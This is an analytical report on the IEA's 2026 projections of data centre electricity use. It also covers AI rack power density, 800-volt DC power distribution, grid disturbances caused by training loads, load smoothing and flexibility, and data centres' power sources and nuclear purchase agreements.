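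If electricity use grew by 50% a year, the data centres needed would soon become impossible to build. In 2030 alone, use would rise by 392 TWh. If the new equipment drew half its rated power on average, that increase would require about 90 GW of new capacity, more than five times what the world's data centres added in 2025. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that one year's capacity would cost $3.6 trillion to $4.5 trillion, whereas the IEA's projection requires investment of $3.9 trillion over five years.

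The IEA is therefore right that the growth rate has to fall, but a small difference in how far it falls has a large effect. If electricity use by AI-focused centres grew by 30% a year instead of 25%, it would reach about 575 TWh in 2030. With the 480 TWh that the Base Case leaves for all other centres, the total would be about 1,055 TWh, again above the Lift-Off Case.

The physical reasons to expect a slowdown over the next two years or so, above all the memory shortage, are convincing. The conflict in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip makers use for cooling and cannot replace.

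These reasons are weaker for 2030. The Base Case has about 20 GW of AI servers a year in 2030, less than the 25 GW that existing memory production could support, and new memory factories should have opened by then. Transformer makers also have time to expand. Grid connections take longest and are the most likely to remain scarce. By 2030, the projected slowdown depends mostly on the grid and on investors.

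### How the range changed between the two reports

The Base Case stayed almost the same, but the other cases changed. In the 2025 report's Lift-Off Case, electricity use tripled by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. In the new report it reaches 1,008 TWh, almost a fifth less. The gap between the Lift-Off Case and the Base Case in 2030 has shrunk from about 300 TWh to 63 TWh, which is less than the increase in data centres' electricity use in 2025 alone.

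Spencer and Singh explain that physical constraints and local opposition have brought the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near term. That makes sense for 2027 but is harder to defend for 2030, because the IEA removed most of the upside after a year in which AI-focused centres grew about twice as fast as its earlier projection implied and spending plans rose sharply.

The new Lift-Off Case is below the 2025 report's version, but the gap nearly closes by 2035. The next table compares the approximate 2035 levels in the 2025 report with the new ones.

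| Case | 2025 report, TWh in 2035 | April 2026 report, TWh in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | about 1,700 | 1,637 | −4% |
| Base | about 1,200 | 1,193 | about 0% |
| High Efficiency | about 970 | 1,013 | +4% |
| Headwinds | about 700 | 942 | +35% |

According to Spencer and Singh, the High Efficiency and Headwinds cases "remain largely unchanged", except that they diverge from the Base Case somewhat later. This is a fair description of the High Efficiency Case in 2035 but not of the Headwinds Case. The projected increase in data centres' annual electricity use between 2024 and 2035 has nearly doubled, from about 285 TWh in the old Headwinds Case to 526 TWh in the new one.

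The fact that the divergence starts later cannot by itself explain such a large gap. The old Headwinds Case ended at about 700 TWh in 2035, and the new one already reaches 833 TWh in 2030. Electricity use in the IEA's new case would have to fall in the early 2030s to return to the old path, but it rises by 2.5% a year.

The report's text also gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, while its data tables give 942 to 1,637 TWh. The upper figures are close, but the text's lower figure is about 240 TWh too low. Both ends of the text's range match the 2025 report, so the IEA probably carried the range over without updating it. The tables are the better source for the April 2026 projection.

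The IEA's range for 2035 is now 695 TWh wide, down from about 1,000 TWh. Its range for 2030 is 175 TWh wide, which is surprisingly narrow given that the IEA calls the industry's future highly uncertain.

### Reasons to expect more

Companies' spending plans are the best evidence that the Base Case is too low for 2030. It requires an average investment of $780 billion a year, and leading technology and cloud companies had already announced $715 billion for 2026. Some of the $715 billion is for other things, and the IEA's figure covers the whole world. Even so, spending would have to do little more than stay near its 2026 level for five years to match the projection.

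The European Commission also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and developers there have planned projects totalling 2.3 times the capacity already installed. In its 2025 report, the IEA expected electricity use by Europe's data centres to rise by only about two-thirds between 2024 and 2030. The IEA's caution is reasonable because the Commission has not secured the power to meet its goal, but Europe could easily exceed that projection.

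Some other forecasters expect faster growth. In November 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, up from 448 TWh in 2025. The 2030 figure is only 4% above the IEA's, but Gartner starts from a lower level, so its forecast increase is 532 TWh, compared with the IEA's 460 TWh. Gartner expects the electricity use of AI servers to grow by about 36% a year. That rate is not directly comparable with the IEA's 25%, which covers whole AI-focused sites, including their cooling and ordinary equipment.

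The 2024 Lawrence Berkeley study by Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. If their use rose steadily to the 2030 level in the IEA's 2025 report, it would be about 330 TWh in 2028. That is almost at the bottom of the study's range, even though the IEA took many of its assumptions about servers from the study.

The highest estimates come from extending past growth. Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of RAND calculated in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) that AI data centres could need 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. If they drew half of that power on average, they would use about 1,430 TWh a year, three times the IEA's figure for AI-focused centres. The calculation would be a poor forecast unless chip factories and grids can expand at the same pace, and the IEA's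 evidence on shortages suggests that they cannot.

The spread of AI agents also raises demand. But until chip supply catches up, the extra demand mostly raises prices and encourages investment. The effect on electricity use should be larger in the 2030s.

Spencer and Singh largely accept this argument for the years after 2030. They write that rapid growth in AI's capabilities and use could push electricity demand above expectations once the physical constraints ease, and they raise the possibility of a case higher than any they have published. The Base Case figure of 1,193 TWh for 2035 therefore looks low. Data centres would reach it by adding only 71 TWh a year after 2025, about as much as they added in 2025.

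### Reasons to expect less

A fall in investment could reduce electricity use more than any shortage would, now that AI companies depend more on outside finance. The market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025, then stagnated as investors began to doubt whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost.

Suppose that data centres added 80 TWh in both 2026 and 2027, and that investors then lost patience and the yearly increase halved. In 2030 data centres would use:

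485 + (2 × 80) + (3 × 40) = 765 TWh

That is well below the new Headwinds Case, which the IEA raised because of strong investment momentum and the spread of energy-intensive uses such as agents. Sites already under construction make a low outcome less likely in the next year or two, but they are weak evidence about 2030. A case in which the boom ends would be more useful to a grid company than one in which it continues slightly more slowly.

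The forecast also relies on planned projects that may not be built. If developers finished every commercial data centre planned at the start of 2026, worldwide capacity would at least double. In the Base Case, electricity use nearly doubles by 2030, which would require most of these projects to go ahead or new ones to replace those that fail. In China, officials including President Xi Jinping have warned against overinvestment, and developers have recently cancelled many projects.

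The IEA partly answers this objection by counting servers, so a developer that applies to build the same project in five places does not inflate the projection. Spencer and Singh also call project pipelines an unreliable guide to future demand. But forecasts of server shipments depend on customers' buying plans, which could shrink just as quickly as a list of proposed buildings.

Electricity use in the High Efficiency Case is only 8% below the Base Case in 2030 and 15% below it in 2035, even though the energy needed for a given AI task may be falling fourfold or more each year. The Base Case already includes large efficiency gains, and more efficient software saves little electricity while computing power is scarce. Efficiency could matter much more if demand for AI levelled off.

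Forecasters have greatly overestimated data centres' electricity use before, but the IEA's method is less prone to this error because it tracks physical equipment over a short period. The Base Case may still be slightly high for ordinary data centres. It implies their use grows by 7 to 8% a year, compared with about 6% in 2025. At 6%, the total in 2030 would be around 40 TWh lower, but the split between AI-focused and ordinary centres is too uncertain to put much weight on this comparison.

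If companies keep investing at their 2026 rate, 945 TWh is more likely to be too low than too high. A collapse in investment is less likely, but it could lower the Base Case total by more than the Lift-Off Case raises it.

### What the IEA has published since April

The IEA's mid-2026 *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, up from 3% in 2025, despite the energy crisis in the Middle East. It lists data centres as one of several causes of this growth, along with industry, household appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps.

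World electricity use would rise by about 2,100 TWh over the two years, to 30,700 TWh. If data centres' use grew at the Base Case's average rate, they would contribute about 150 TWh, or 7% of the increase. That is close to their share of world growth in 2025, which was about 8%.

The newer figure for 2030, roughly 1,000 TWh, comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which the IEA published on 19 November. Euronews reported that the figure belongs to the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an analysis for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. It leaves out pledges without firm policies behind them. The scenario covers the whole energy system, so it does not exactly match the Base Case, which the IEA designed for data centres alone.

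The new figure is about 5% higher than the 950 TWh in the April summary, and almost the same as April's Lift-Off Case. Taken at face value, the IEA's central projection rose to the top of its April range in seven months. But rounding may explain part of the change. In April the agency called 485 TWh "almost 500", and it could similarly have rounded a projection of 970 TWh to "roughly 1,000". Evans found that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's outlook, although that finding covers the whole energy system.

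A projection of 1,000 TWh would fit the evidence on spending better than the April figure does, but it would still require growth to slow. Electricity use by all data centres would grow by an average of just under 16% a year from 2025. If AI-focused centres accounted for the whole increase over the April figure, their use would grow by about 27% a year, little more than half the 2025 rate.

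## How AI changes the electrical load of a data centre

Most of the growth the IEA projects is in AI-focused centres. These draw much more power per square metre than conventional ones, so engineers have to redesign the cooling and wiring. Their power draw can also change by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which can disturb the grid.

### Power density and cooling

Engineers usually measure power density as the power draw of one rack. Spencer and Singh trace its rise through generations of Nvidia chips. In 2020, a rack of 32 Ampere chips, rated at 400 W each, drew about 13 kW. A Blackwell rack holds 72 chips rated at 1,000 W each and draws 130 kW. Nvidia has announced 600 kW per rack for the Rubin generation, which is roughly the peak demand of 65 households in a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator.

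The 2020 figure is probably too low. The 32 chips alone would draw 12.8 kW, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, networking and storage that the IEA says it included. In the Blackwell rack, everything except the AI chips draws 58 of the 130 kW. If the same proportions held for the Ampere rack, it would have drawn about 23 kW, and density would have risen almost sixfold between the two generations instead of tenfold.

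Designers pack AI chips close together because the fastest links between them use copper cables that work only over short distances. According to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, power per chip rose by 75% from the Hopper generation to Blackwell. Power per rack rose 3.4-fold, because Nvidia linked 72 chips into one system.

The 600 kW rack, called Kyber, may arrive late. Nvidia planned it for 2027 (Fudzilla, 2025, *Nvidia wants to kill off AC power in AI data centres*). In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems making a large circuit board had delayed it to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia denied this (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*), but its chief executive did not address the Kyber reports when he promised "giant amounts" of Rubin hardware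 a few days later (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell more of its existing racks instead (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*). If it does, the fourfold rise in density that the IEA expects by 2027 will take longer.

Higher rack density does not by itself raise electricity use. A hall with 100 MW of computing equipment could hold about 770 Blackwell racks or 167 racks of 600 kW. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the 600 kW racks release from far fewer cabinets. Removing 600 kW of heat with a coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 50 cubic metres of air or 14 litres of water a second. Dense AI racks therefore increasingly need liquid cooling, which could also make the waste heat easier to reuse.

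### Why designers want 800-volt direct current

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a low voltage requires a large current. Today's AI racks distribute power internally at 54 volts of direct current (DC). At 600 kW, the difference between 54 and 800 volts is large:

- 600,000 W ÷ 54 V = 11,100 amps
- 600,000 W ÷ 800 V = 750 amps

Nvidia estimates that a 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper bars. It also says the racks of a 1 GW data centre could need half a million tons of copper, but by the first estimate a thousand 1 MW racks would need at most 200 tonnes. Lack of space is a stronger objection to 54 volts than copper use. Nvidia says that at this voltage, the power supplies for a 1 MW rack would leave no room for computing equipment.

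Power usually reaches the racks as alternating current (AC) at around 400 volts. Designers want to replace this with DC at 800 volts. The benefit of doubling the voltage follows from the formula for the power a cable wastes as heat:

loss = current² × resistance

Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the squared term to a quarter. A cable with a quarter of the copper cross-section has four times the resistance, so the loss stays the same:

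(½)² × 4 = 1

This is why the IEA says the cable can be four times smaller. In practice the saving is smaller, because a thin cable gets hotter than a thick one that gives off the same amount of heat. If engineers keep the current per square millimetre unchanged, they save half the copper and halve the loss. The trade publication Converge Digest puts the saving at about 45%.

Distributing power as DC also removes some of the conversions between the grid and the chip. In a typical centre today, a transformer lowers the grid voltage to about 415 volts AC. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which covers short outages. Power supplies in the rack convert it to 54 volts DC, and further converters lower the voltage for the chips. In Nvidia's design, equipment at the edge of the building converts grid power directly to 800 volts DC, and a converter beside the chip lowers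 it to 12 volts.

Every conversion wastes some electricity. If each step were 97% efficient, four steps would deliver 88.5% of the power and two would deliver 94.1%:

- 100 MW ÷ 0.97⁴ = 113 MW
- 100 MW ÷ 0.97² = 106 MW

The site would need about 6% less electricity for the same computing. This saving is useful, but it is less than half of one year's growth in data centres' electricity use at the 2025 rate. It may also not show up in PUE, because losses in a rack's own power supplies count as use by computing equipment, while losses in a converter at the edge of the building count as overhead. Moving the conversion out of the rack can therefore worsen a site's PUE while reducing its total electricity use.

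The change has barely begun. Nvidia is developing the system with Google and Microsoft, according to its *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. Nvidia planned to offer a rack that supplies 800 volts inside existing AC buildings in the second half of 2026, and a larger unit for whole rows in 2027. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce as saying that the power rack is optional for buyers of the first Rubin systems.

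The Chinese company Envision says an 800-volt system at its campus in Ulanqab is already powering AI workloads. *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the system as a world first. But *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Caixin that Envision was still completing the first phase of the campus.

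Solid-state transformers, which use semiconductors to convert grid power, need 70% less material than conventional ones. Manufacturers do not yet sell large ones commercially, and several components depend heavily on Chinese suppliers. Spencer and Singh expect many data centres to keep traditional designs.

### Why the load swings

A conventional data centre runs thousands of unrelated jobs, whose rises and falls in power use largely cancel out. Training a large AI model is a single job spread across thousands of chips. Each chip calculates its part, exchanges results with the others, and starts the next round at the same moment they do. Power use is high during the calculation and falls during the exchange. According to Nvidia, a rack can go from about 30% of its maximum power to 100% and back within milliseconds.

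Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 0.35 kW either side of its average. If the chips vary independently, their total draw typically varies by about 35 kW, because the total of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of chips. If they all rise and fall together, it varies by 3,500 kW, a hundred times as much.

Spencer and Singh cite one block of an AI training centre whose load jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second:

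(30 MW − 6 MW) ÷ 0.25 s = 96 MW per second

Gas turbines derived from jet engines are among the quicker kinds of power plant, but they take about five minutes to reach full output after starting. After that, they can change their output by around 50% of capacity per minute. A 50 MW turbine could therefore add about 0.4 MW per second and would need almost a minute to supply the extra 24 MW. An onsite power plant cannot follow such a load without storage.

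Power swings may be smaller during inference, when companies use trained models, than during training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out that inference can run on smaller groups of synchronised servers. The IEA believes that inference now uses more electricity than training, so the swings may grow more slowly than AI's total electricity use.

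### What the swings can do to a grid

A sudden change in a large load shifts the voltage on nearby lines, which can make lights flicker and disturb other customers' equipment. A load that rises and falls regularly can also amplify oscillations in the grid if its swings match a frequency at which generators and the lines between them tend to oscillate.

*Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, describes how the effects of swings in a data centre's power demand depend on their speed. Swings slower than about one cycle a second can make distant groups of power plants oscillate against each other. At roughly 1 to 2.5 cycles a second, they can affect generators within the same plant. Above about 5 cycles a second, they can twist turbine shafts back and forth until the metal weakens.

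Small swings can matter if they continue long enough. According to Shamseldein and colleagues, the risk of early component failure becomes credible when sustained fluctuations reach 1 to 2% of a generator's rated power. For a 500 MW generator, that is 5 to 10 MW at its terminals. A swing every five seconds would repeat more than 17,000 times a day.

Shamseldein and colleagues also describe two real cases. In Texas, power swings of about 37 MW, at 23 cycles a second, shrank only after one large electricity user cut its load, which confirmed the source. In the area served by the utility Dominion Energy, a voltage oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second grew in a district with many data centres, particularly after nearby hydropower plants reduced their output. The evidence for the cause is weaker in the second case, and they do not attribute either case to AI training.

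The largest disturbances so far have come from data centres disconnecting. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) reports that dozens of sites in Northern Virginia cut their use by 1,500 MW in July 2024 and by 1,800 MW in February 2025. Protective equipment inside the buildings caused the cuts, and neither the sites nor the grid operator had coordinated its settings. When that much demand disappears, generators suddenly produce too much power, and grid frequency and voltage can rise. The smaller event was more than 60 times as large as the recorded 24 MW jump. In places with many data centres, the way sites react to grid faults is probably a more urgent problem than the fluctuating demand from AI training.

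### Smoothing the load

Capacitors near the racks can absorb or release power within milliseconds, which reduces battery wear from constant charging and discharging. Batteries in the racks or beside the grid connection handle changes lasting seconds to minutes, such as the start and end of a training run.

Smoothing takes little stored energy. While the 50 MW turbine in the earlier example ramped up by 24 MW, a battery would need to supply the shrinking gap for 58 seconds:

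½ × 24 MW × 58 s ÷ 3,600 = 0.19 MWh

Making batteries respond quickly enough is harder. Shamseldein and colleagues report that batteries which react to the grid's electrical signals offset only 40 to 60% of load swings. Batteries that follow direct measurements of the load can offset nearly all of them, but they must respond within a few milliseconds to counter the faster oscillations. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes designing such controls as an open challenge.

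Operators can also smooth the load without storage by making the chips waste power. Software can give idle chips pointless calculations, or circuits in the hardware can keep power use above a set floor. If a rack spends a tenth of its time at 30% power and the rest at full power, it averages 93%. A floor of 90% would raise the average to 99% and increase electricity use by about 6%. If the rack spent half its time at 30%, the same floor would increase electricity use by 46%.

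Companies have tried to reduce power swings on real systems. Google reduced their size by 47% by changing the software that prepares programs for its chips, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the gaps in a training run with dummy calculations. Its developers rejected one version because it would have required large changes to the AI software itself.

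Energy storage in the rack avoids both the waste and the software changes. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at Stanford University that kept power swings within grid limits. The prototype was rated at 10 kW, less than a tenth of the power of a Blackwell rack, so the design has not yet been demonstrated at the scale operators need.

The IEA projects that battery storage at data centres will grow from around 5 GW in 2025 to between 20 and 25 GW in 2030, with 10 to 12 GW of that in the United States. These figures exclude UPS systems, whose capacity the IEA expects to rise by more than 100 GW. If data centres' capacity factor stays at 48%, the Base Case implies about 225 GW of installed capacity in 2030, so the batteries could supply roughly a tenth of it. How long they could do so depends on how much energy they store, which gigawatts do not measure.

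### Flexible demand and non-firm connections

Batteries that store enough energy can also help a data centre draw less from the grid when demand is high. Utilities build power plants and lines to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of this equipment has spare capacity at other times. A new data centre adds to the peak only if it keeps running at full power during the few hours of highest demand.

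The IEA found that existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data centre capacity it projects to 2035 if data centres were flexible for between 0.1% and 1% of the year, or 9 to 88 hours.

This is a strong argument for flexibility, but it does not remove the need for new grid equipment. Factories, electric vehicles and air conditioners will compete for the same spare capacity. A data centre may also need a new line or substation to connect, even if it uses little power at the peak.

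Spencer and Singh describe three ways to provide flexibility:

- **Onsite equipment.** Batteries or gas turbines can replace power from the grid while the computers keep running. Carrying 24 MW through a four-hour peak would take 96 MWh, about 500 times as much energy as covering the turbine's ramp. A battery that an operator buys only for smoothing would therefore help little.
- **Cooling.** An operator can briefly reduce cooling. The potential is small at the most efficient sites. At the hyperscale average PUE of 1.13, cooling and all other overhead account for less than 12% of electricity use.
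- **Computing work.** An operator can delay jobs that are not urgent or move them to another region. Training runs are easier to postpone than answers to users' questions.

Changing the computing work has the largest potential but faces the most obstacles. A colocation firm often does not know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it cannot tell which jobs could wait. Its contracts may also impose heavy penalties for interruptions.

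The financial obstacle is probably the largest. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $1 an hour per kilowatt when written off over five years. Large industrial users pay as little as 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in some US states. An owner that leaves equipment idle for an hour therefore saves far less on electricity than the equipment costs for that hour.

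Flexibility is more attractive to operators if it lets a centre open sooner. Accepting 88 hours of cuts a year would reduce operation by at most 440 hours over five years, while connecting one year earlier would add 8,760 hours. Spencer and Singh therefore expect faster grid connections to attract operators more than payments for reducing demand. They mention several pilot projects that test flexible operation but report no results from them.

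A non-firm connection puts this exchange into a contract. To plan for the cuts in supply, a data centre operator needs to know how long they can last and what can trigger them.

Regulators are still writing the rules for large electricity users. Texas requires them to reduce demand in grid emergencies, according to the Compute Law Blog. However, Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) found few technical standards in US states for how sites should make such cuts or how quickly their load may change. In June 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for large users, Power Magazine reports. The same month, California's grid operator, CAISO, published a draft, *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), based partly on simulations of AI training centres.

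## Where the electricity comes from

Most data centres draw their power from the grid, so their sources of electricity depend largely on the mix of power plants in their region. Operators also sign contracts with particular wind farms, solar farms and nuclear plants. Those contracts can help finance clean power, but a data centre still runs on whatever its local grid supplies at the time.

### The mix in 2030

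Spencer and Singh expect power plants to generate over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, which is more than the 945 TWh the centres will use. The rest covers losses in power lines and the electricity that power plants use themselves. In 2024, plants generated 460 TWh to supply about 415 TWh. The same ratio in 2030 gives:

945 TWh × (460 ÷ 415) = 1,047 TWh

The next table compares 2024 with 2030. The 2024 levels are calculated from shares that the IEA (2025) published. The 2030 coal figure is calculated as a fifth of the total, the share the IEA expects.

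| Source | 2024, TWh | 2030, TWh | Increase, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 124 | 360 | 236 |
| Natural gas | 120 | 340 | 220 |
| Coal | 138 | about 210 | about 70 |
| Nuclear | 69 | nearly 120 | about 50 |
| All sources | 460 | about 1,050 | about 590 |

Coal was the largest source of electricity for data centres in 2024. It will be the third-largest by 2030, although it will generate more than it did in 2024. Renewables and gas together will supply about two-thirds of the total.

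The IEA now expects data centres to depend more on fossil fuels than it did in its 2025 report, although its projection of their electricity use has not changed. In 2025 it expected renewable generation for data centres to grow by 22% a year from 2024, which would have brought it to about 410 TWh in 2030. The new projection is about 50 TWh lower. Gas and coal are now expected to provide about half of the growth to 2030, compared with "over 40%" in the earlier report.

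Spencer and Singh link the strong growth of gas to the increasing number of planned gas projects, some of them at data centres. US utilities had begun to favour gas before the 2025 report. At the end of 2024 they planned to add 84 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2035, 32 GW more than a year earlier. Their plans for wind and solar were still much larger, at 260 GW, but had fallen by 20 GW. The utilities cited congested grids, thin reserve capacity and data centres' need for reliable power.

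The sources of data centres' electricity vary widely by region. In the United States, gas supplies over 40%, renewables 24%, coal around 20% and nuclear close to 15%. In China, coal supplies about 70%. Europe's supply is much cleaner, and the IEA expected renewables and nuclear to provide 85% of its data centres' electricity by 2030.

### What companies buy and what their sites use

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a generator, often at a fixed price. The buyer gets a predictable cost and can count the electricity towards its climate targets. The steady income helps the generator borrow money to build.

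A generator that sells renewable electricity to a company may be hundreds of kilometres from the company's data centre and may produce most of its power when the data centre needs it least. The company can therefore buy as much renewable electricity as it uses while its servers run partly on gas and coal. The IEA's generation figures describe the power data centres physically use, based on local grids and any onsite plants.

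Data-centre companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable power purchase agreements in 2025, by volume. Their contracts covered more than 40 TWh a year, including about 16 TWh in the United States and nearly 15 TWh in Europe. The European volume was almost four times the growth in their data centres' electricity use there that year, but in the United States use grew by 41 TWh, more than twice the contracted volume.

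The comparison suggests that new renewable contracts in the United States are not keeping up with data centres' growth. It does not show that Europe has solved its supply problem, because some of the European contracts may cover electricity that data centres were already using.

According to the IEA's summary, the sector's renewable power purchase agreements (PPAs) equal "almost half the sector's current consumption". The underlying chapter compares PPAs only with the electricity use of hyperscale and colocation centres, which was 370 TWh in 2025. Half of that is 185 TWh, or 38% of what all data centres used. That is still more than the renewable electricity that data centres physically used in 2025, which was below 160 TWh based on the IEA's figures.

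### Annual and hourly matching

Most companies match their electricity use with renewable power over a whole year. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 876 GWh a year, and its owner contracts for solar farms that generate the same amount. On paper the site runs entirely on solar power. But solar farms produce nothing at night and far more than 100 MW at midday. In the United States, such a contract covers only about 40% of the site's use hour by hour:

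- solar power generated when the site needs it: 350 GWh
- power from other sources: 526 GWh

The solar farms' surplus, also 526 GWh, goes to other customers. If it replaces gas power, it can offset much of the pollution from the electricity the data centre uses at night. It offsets less where solar already supplies most of the midday power.

Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use with low-emissions supply in every hour by 2030. Under this hourly matching, surplus power at noon does not count towards use at midnight. Google has worked with the US utilities NV Energy and Xcel Energy on special tariffs that bring new clean power to the grid.

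For its 2025 report, the IEA modelled the cost of meeting constant demand with combinations of wind, solar and batteries, in more than 1,000 cases across over 100 regions. In the United States, onshore wind sized to match annual use covered almost 65% of hourly demand, and a mix of wind and solar covered 70%. Adding batteries could raise coverage to 80% at about the same cost as matching annual use.

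Annual matching without batteries saves the owner money on equipment, but it leaves more demand for the grid to meet, and buying this power offsets much of the saving. At 80% coverage, the total cost in the United States was about $80 per megawatt-hour, in line with the average industrial price before fixed grid charges. It was about $100 in Europe and $70 in China, below the average industrial price in many countries and provinces.

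The last few hours are much harder to cover because they include long, still and dark periods. To get through these, the owner needs extra wind turbines, solar panels and batteries that are rarely useful at other times. In the United States, covering nearly every hour costs more than 50% above the industrial grid price. The premium in China is 5%, because equipment is cheaper there. In Europe, raising coverage from 90% to 99% increases the cost from $105 to just under $150 per megawatt-hour.

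The IEA probably underestimated the cost for companies whose electricity price changes hourly. It assumed they would pay the average industrial price whenever wind, solar and batteries fell short, but grid power is often most expensive at those times. This weakens the comparison with ordinary grid power more than the comparison with annual matching, because a company with annual matching would buy even more electricity in the expensive hours. The finding that 80% hourly matching costs no more than annual matching is therefore fairly solid.

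### Nuclear contracts for existing plants

Nuclear plants can run day and night, so they suit hourly matching. Between 2024 and March 2026, data-centre companies signed firm PPAs for 7.1 GW of nuclear power, mostly from existing plants. For most of these contracts, the owner has made a final investment decision, a commitment to spend the money. Buyers usually commit for up to 25 years.

On 6 October 2026, Google agreed to buy another 3.6 GW from Constellation, the owner of many US nuclear plants. Only 890 MW of that will be new, and it will come from uprates, which are upgrades to turbines, steam generators and control systems that let a reactor produce more electricity. The table lists this and other recent deals, with figures from Spencer and Singh and from World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

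| Buyer | Plant | Capacity | What the contract supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 MW | Restart |
| Amazon | Susquehanna | up to 1,920 MW | Supply from an existing plant |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs | 190 MW of new capacity | Uprate and longer operation |
| Google | 11 Constellation reactors | 890 MW of new capacity | Uprates, the first by 2028 |
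| Google | Other Constellation supply | 2,700 MW | Supply from existing plants |
| Google | Vogtle and Hatch | about 96 MW of new capacity | Uprates |
| Google | Loviisa, Finland | up to half the plant | Uprates and operation until 2050 |
| Oracle | Point Beach | part of the plant | Supply from an existing plant |

Oracle's deal still needs approval from Wisconsin's regulator. Constellation's contracts with Google and Amazon together support almost 1.1 GW of new capacity, as Walton (2026) reports in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*.

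A contract with a plant that would have kept running anyway mostly changes who pays for the power and who can claim it, without adding electricity to the grid. Constellation argues that its 2,700 MW agreement keeps existing plants economically viable. This is plausible, because US nuclear plants have closed when they could not compete with cheaper power. But the argument is weaker when electricity demand is rising and buyers are competing for nuclear power.

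The benefit of an uprate is clearer. Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion in the 890 MW that Google is supporting:

$4.3 billion ÷ 890,000 kW = about $4,800 per kW

That is roughly a tenth of what an AI data centre costs per kilowatt, so a technology company can pay a high price for reliable power without greatly raising the total cost of its computing.

Restarting closed nuclear plants could add more electricity. The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart Crane in Pennsylvania, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Google has a contract for Duane Arnold. As of mid-October, no commercial reactor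 was known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

Crane has made steady progress. In June, federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from another plant (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In July, nuclear regulators said the plant was on track to produce electricity by mid-2027 (The Express, *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027*, 2026). They completed their environmental review in September and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation's own target is to restart the plant before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026).

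Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, told the Associated Press that owners could make the plants safe to run but were not spending enough to do so. He said that engineers designed most US plants for the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and that climate change is making extreme weather worse. A storm damaged Duane Arnold in 2020, two months before its planned closure.

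If the three restarted plants ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 18 TWh a year. The uprates whose capacity is listed in the table would add about 9 TWh. Together, these would equal a little over half of the increase in nuclear power for data centres that the IEA projects by 2030.

Data centres also get nuclear power from the grid, so the IEA's projection depends less on these projects than this suggests. When a data centre opens in a region with many reactors, the IEA counts part of its supply as nuclear even if no reactor produces more electricity.

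### Small modular reactors and geothermal power

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are low-output nuclear reactors that developers plan to build largely in factories. Plans for SMRs to supply data centres grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by January 2026. Most of these plans are looser agreements than power purchase agreements and lack firm finance. The IEA does not expect the first reactors before about 2030.

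If built, 45 GW of small modular reactors (SMRs) running at 90% output would generate about 355 TWh a year, nearly five times the nuclear power data centres used in 2025. But in the Base Case of its 2025 report, the IEA expected less than 20 GW of new nuclear capacity for data centres between 2030 and 2035. Technology companies had announced more than 20 GW of SMRs when that report was published, and the total has since about doubled.

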